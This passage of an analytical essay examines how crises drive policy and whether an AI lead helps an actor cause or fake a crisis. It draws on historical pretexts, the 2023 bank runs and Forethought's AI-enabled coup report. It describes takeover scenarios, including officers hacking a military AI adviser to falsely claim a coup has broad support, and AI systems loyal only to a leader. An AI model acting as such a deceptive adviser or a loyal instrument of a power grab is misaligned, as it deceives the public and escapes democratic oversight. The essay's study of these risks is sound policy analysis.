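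*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, turns this into advice. It argues that officials in Washington are easier to meet than outsiders think and often agree with what they hear, but are waiting for an opening. It advises advocates to publish their predictions and proposals, wait, and then "ruthlessly exploit the good-enough crisis" by pointing out, ideally truthfully, that they predicted it and producing a binder of policies. Others on the forum want every AI policy organisation to keep a detailed checklist for the few crises it thinks most likely and update it twice a year, because they expect nobody to have time to think once a crisis begins.

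Readers of the post raised good objections. One noted that a policymaker in a crisis should expect plenty of ready-made proposals, some from much less honest groups than others. Another pointed out that the Trump administration had made many radical changes without any obvious crisis. A third thought the upheaval in Washington in early 2025 was an excellent time to pitch ideas, but conceded that officials were probably talking only to people they had trusted beforehand, a limit that also applies to a rival with a draft ready.

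*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement on AI close to impossible until a disaster makes inaction unacceptable. It recommends that governments jointly prepare modular "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, with agreed red lines, that countries could adopt quickly. Governments would also give national AI safety institutes formal roles in a crisis and define in advance, under democratic control, the conditions that activate emergency measures. The main evidence is that the response to the 2008 financial crisis relied on central banks, finance ministries and the G20, all of which already existed. Poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed, which suggests that governments that wait for an AI crisis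 before preparing might have little say too.

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), from Vanderbilt University, plans for a financial crisis caused by overinvestment in AI. Ramzanali expects Congress to search hurriedly for ideas after a crash and set aside any reform that takes time to work out, so he wants it to start debating now. His proposals include limits on deals in which AI companies and their suppliers invest in one another, a public cloud made from abandoned data centres, and a ban on advertising based on surveillance. The limits on deals address a possible cause of the crash, while the advertising ban, like the tax breaks in the 2008 bank rescue, is something its supporters would want even without a crisis.

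### Leicht's case against counting on wake-up calls

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht thinks that many people in AI policy rely on a future shock to make their unpopular proposals popular, and he doubts this will work. A shock may never come. Safeguards could stop the small disasters that would have been warnings, near-misses rarely make headlines, and jobs may disappear too gradually for any one week to look like a crisis.

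The shock may also come without anyone recognising AI's role in it. A cyberattack carried out with AI looks much like any other until investigators have finished, and by then the window has closed. Serious public debate about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory began only years after the pandemic did. Or the shock may draw attention to the wrong risk. A convincing fake video could cause a stock market panic and lead to laws about fake videos, and by the time something worse happened, politicians would already have taken sides. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built to stop a German invasion, which German forces bypassed in 1940.

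The events of 2026 partly support him. The intrusion at Hugging Face did little lasting damage but alarmed Washington, so a near-miss can matter more than he allowed. The order against Anthropic followed a laboratory finding, with no known attack. But the September alarm produced no law, although several bills were ready. His argument seems sounder for legislatures, which need public pressure to act, than for officials who can act on a private report.

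One answer to Leicht is to prepare without predicting which crisis will come. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government must be able to do, such as shutting down a deployed model or mobilising the right agencies, and rates each ability against a wide range of scenarios. In the pilot, most of the abilities would not have been usable in time without preparation, and the gaps were worst for loss of control over AI and for concentrations of power. The pilot rated only 13 of 65 abilities, with at most two raters each, and the paper treats the results as an illustration. It uses Britain as a cautionary example, because the country ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk for years and then faced a virus that people spread without symptoms. Even so, the influenza bill gave officials most of the text for a law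 in March 2020, though a plan for the wrong disaster can also supply powers that nobody turns out to need.

### What separates preparation from exploitation

Anyone who prepares for a policy window hopes to use it, so having a draft ready isn't evidence of good or bad intent. It matters more whether other people could read the draft beforehand. Ramzanali and Chatham House published theirs, so critics have months to find the flaws. Congress had two days to review the Tonkin resolution because the Johnson administration had kept its draft secret. Secrecy can have a good reason, as it did for the Treasury before the panic of 2008, but it still leaves legislators little time to study the draft before they vote.

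A proposal should also address what is known so far about what happened, and leave the rest for later. It is doubtful that the Combating Terrorism Act of September 2001 met this standard, because nobody had yet established whether its powers would have stopped the attacks. The people who gain powers under a proposal should not decide when those powers end. Chatham House's conditions for activating emergency measures would be safer with equally clear conditions for ending them.

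AI makes the first of these tests harder to apply. When a serious bill took a month to write, anyone who wanted one ready for a crisis had to write it in advance, and they might publish the draft to win support, or it might leak. If a team can use AI to write the bill in the two days after the trigger, there is no earlier draft to publish or leak.

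## Whether an AI lead helps an actor cause or fake a crisis

An actor can manufacture a crisis by faking evidence of an event that never happened, exaggerating one that did, or secretly causing one and blaming somebody else. Göring exaggerated when he presented a real fire as a communist uprising. According to two courts, Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke a real attack. The reported second Tonkin attack shows what false evidence can do, although the people who supplied it seem to have made an honest mistake.

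### Verification time against decision time

A false trigger works only if checking it takes longer than making the decision, so that the people who could stop the decision learn the truth too late. Hindenburg signed the fire decree within a day of the Reichstag fire, almost ten months before a court gave its verdict on the fire. Congress passed the Tonkin resolution in three days, and a Senate committee made the patrol commander's doubts public three and a half years later. In Seoul, the legislators knew from the start that there was no emergency, and they ended martial law within hours.

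Whether a lie about a crisis works therefore depends heavily on the legal route. Suppose investigators need ten days to find out who carried out a cyberattack. An order under a standing emergency power, which can take a day, would already be in force. A statute that took 18 days, like the bank rescue, would still be in Congress, and members could vote it down. But the findings help only if the investigators are free to publish them, and those who investigated the Reichstag fire in 1933 answered to Göring. Once a decision has been made, the lie has to last only until the decision is hard to undo.

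### How AI changes both times

AI can speed up the drafting of a law, but it can save little time on an executive order, which may take only a day without it. AI's effect on verification time is harder to predict, because forgers and investigators can use the same tools.

It is hard to fake an event in a public place for long. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, and American share prices dipped for a few minutes. The local fire department soon denied that anything had happened. Far fewer people can inspect a computer network. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and its makers had planted clues in it that pointed to North Korea. Security researchers showed that the clues were false about a month later, and the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers in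 October 2020. Better AI would help a forger plant more convincing clues, but it would also help investigators compare an attack with thousands of earlier ones.

AI could also reduce the number of witnesses. Yoon's drone flights needed officers and crews, whom prosecutors could later question. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research group Forethought, argues that a leader could eventually replace such people with AI systems loyal only to the leader. But Forethought's later article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that AI systems create records automatically, which in principle makes them easier to audit than people. Those records would speed up verification only if someone other than the culprit held them.

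### Bank runs, where a rumour can come true

Unlike most false alarms, a false rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. *A Risk Mitigation Model of Monetary Ecosystem with Stablecoins* (2025) gives an example based on a standard model by the economists Diamond and Dybvig. In the example, a bank's assets are worth $1.00 for each dollar of deposits if it holds them until they mature, but only $0.70 if it has to sell them quickly. The table shows what this means for a bank with $100 of deposits and no spare cash.

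| Customers withdraw | Assets the bank has to sell, at full value | Assets left | Left for each dollar still deposited |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 | $1.00 |
| $35 | $50 | $50 | $0.77 |
| $56 | $80 | $20 | $0.45 |
| $70 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

When a rumour spreads that a bank is failing, customers can safely leave their money there only if the other customers do the same. A journalist who checked the bank's books on Monday could correctly report that the rumour was false, but withdrawals could make it true by Tuesday. A correction has to reach customers before they move their money, which they can now do on a phone in minutes.

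Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $175 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, most of it above the $250,000 insurance limit. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion within 24 hours, and California's regulator closed the bank that Friday.

The law normally requires the FDIC, the deposit insurer, to deal with a failed bank in whichever way costs its insurance fund least, which can leave large depositors with losses. The Treasury secretary can make an exception if this would seriously harm the economy, but only after two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board recommend it and the secretary consults the president. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, found that this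 process took roughly two days. On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank as well, and the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank would have access to their money on Monday. They made the same promise to Signature's depositors.

The FDIC later estimated that covering the uninsured deposits at the two banks cost about $15.8 billion, according to remarks by its chair that Compliance Alliance published. The law requires other banks to repay that loss. It also requires a GAO review, which came out 22 months after the decision. GAO found that the guarantee had probably prevented further instability, but could not determine what would have happened without it.

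Social media seems to have made the run worse, but the bank's losses were real. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) found that banks with a large presence on Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it than other banks. The effect was stronger at banks already at risk of a run. The amount of attention on Twitter predicted losses, especially when people retweeted widely, but negative tweets did not make the run worse. If that holds generally, a forger would need a large audience more than an alarming message.

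A rumour can also affect similar banks very differently. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which simulates depositors with AI models, measured how far Twitter activity about Silicon Valley Bank spread to activity about other banks. One regional bank had only a fifth of First Republic's spillover, although their finances were fairly similar. The researchers chose that bank because its link to Silicon Valley Bank was weak, so the gap is not typical.

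*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month, though only two banks failed. A small number of large depositors drove the runs. Weak finances made a run more likely, but many equally weak banks escaped. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog, reports that the unusual outflows lasted only two days and stopped on 14 March.

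A British study from early 2025 examined whether someone could use AI to start a bank run. The research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed people AI-made stories and memes suggesting that their bank was in trouble. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6 percent of the 500 people polled were extremely likely to move their money and another 27.2 percent somewhat likely. The researchers projected that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits. That figure deserves little confidence, because it rests on what people said they would do after being asked to look at material that most people would scroll past on social media. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) also quotes the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, warning that AI disinformation could cause "acute crises".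 But OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, classes the danger as a hazard because the report described no run caused by AI.

A run on one bank would also be an odd way to gain political power. The government would most likely respond by protecting depositors, which might suit a speculator or a hostile state but would give a domestic faction very little. Congress granted large new powers only in a much wider panic, like that of 2008.

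### What AI-assisted campaigns and attacks have achieved

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two covert campaigns. One, a Russian campaign, ran a fake research institute in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the institute's local researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

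According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles, and it posted more after the war with the United States began in February. In that respect, it exploited a real crisis rather than faking one.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that stories placed in established news outlets apparently reached more people than fake social media accounts did. AI had made the text easy to produce, but the operators still needed a publisher that readers trusted. In reports to their superiors, who presumably wanted good news, they also claimed to have drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. Denials and one politician's response are much smaller effects than an emergency law.

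OpenAI could see these reports because the operators had written them with ChatGPT. A government using its own capable model would leave no such record with an outside company, so exposing an actor with an AI lead would probably take longer.

The best-documented cyberattack of 2025 involved spying. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of an attack on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out its extent, and told the public in November. No emergency measure followed. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 alarmed Congress far more, but it did not lead to a law either.

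Alarm about an influence campaign can have a larger effect than the campaign itself. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents that described a coordinated effort to promote him on TikTok and suggested Russian involvement. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing among other things the opaque use of digital technology and AI. Later that month the investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced part of the TikTok promotion to a campaign that a governing party had paid for. The court may still have been right that the campaign broke electoral law, but it ruled before anyone had publicly established who was behind it.

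### Emergencies and pretexts in the Forethought report

Forethought mainly worries that a few people could seize a country once AI can replace soldiers and officials. Most of what its report says about emergencies involves no deception. A threat of war could push an army to deploy AI weapons before anyone has checked whose orders they obey. A pandemic or natural disaster could let a head of state use emergency powers to bring in AI systems with very little oversight. AI may also cause upheaval itself, through lost jobs or new political conflicts, and upheaval has been associated with more coups in the past.

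The report also includes a fictional scenario with a manufactured crisis. A head of state gains sole access to the most capable AI, uses it to win elections, watches the public, and takes selected opponents to court. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

The scenario does not explain how the false accusation would survive scrutiny by allied intelligence agencies, private security firms and the accused country. But by then the leader has removed most of the checks on his power, and the attack speeds up a takeover that is already well advanced, so he might not need the accusation to survive for long.

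In another scenario, some officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on and make it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. Tom Davidson, the report's lead author, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that soldiers want to be on the winning side, so they back whoever they expect other soldiers to back. Plotters have traditionally seized radio stations to announce that they have already won. The lie has to last only a few hours, and an adviser that everybody consults would work better than a radio station. The report therefore recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers.

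All of this depends on AI much more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025. Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" whether a leader could stage a coup with only exclusive access to AI advice and no loyal AI systems in the army and government. He also expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

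Several of Forethought's proposals would speed up verification. AI systems could alert independent overseers when someone asks for help with a coup, and legislators from every major party could have access to the same strategic tools as the executive. The later article adds an automatic tracker of emergency declarations and better ways to prove where a document or video came from.

### Reasons to wait for a real crisis

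An actor who causes or fakes a crisis can be severely punished if exposed. Yoon received 23 years in prison for the drone flights, whereas it is legal to have a bill ready when a bank fails. Forethought argues that takeovers usually need secrecy because too many people would object if they knew. But Yoon stood trial because martial law failed, and Göring went unpunished for his story about an uprising while the Nazis were in power. The threat of punishment therefore mainly deters people who expect independent courts to outlast their plans.

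A manufactured crisis is also hard to control. North Korea did not fire back at Yoon's drones. Cipriani and colleagues found that many banks escaped the March 2023 run despite looking as weak as those it hit. Even someone who could start a panic could not be sure where it would spread. Better forecasting might help, but there have been too few comparable crises to test such forecasts well.

Real crises are also fairly common. In less than 20 years the United States had a major terrorist attack, a financial collapse and a pandemic, and presidents have also declared emergencies over long-standing problems such as the trade deficit. A patient actor with a finished proposal can usually wait for a crisis. A leader who faces an election, an impeachment or a trial on a fixed date may not have time to wait, and is the most likely to be tempted to cause or fake one.

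Of the three ways to manufacture a crisis, exaggerating a real event is the most plausible today. The public can already see that something has happened, the exaggeration requires few accomplices, and an official who is caught can plead an honest mistake. AI can produce a detailed case for the worst interpretation within hours, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a large number of specific claims sways people even when some are false. Faking an event makes sense mainly when few outsiders can check, as with an intrusion into a secret network. Causing one is a real possibility in cyberspace, where finding the culprit can take weeks or years, but it carries the greatest risk of uncontrolled damage and severe punishment.

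The order against Anthropic's models took officials about a day, which shows how easily an exaggeration could succeed. There is no proof that anybody overstated the flaw Amazon found, but if somebody had, the models would have been offline before outside experts could say so.
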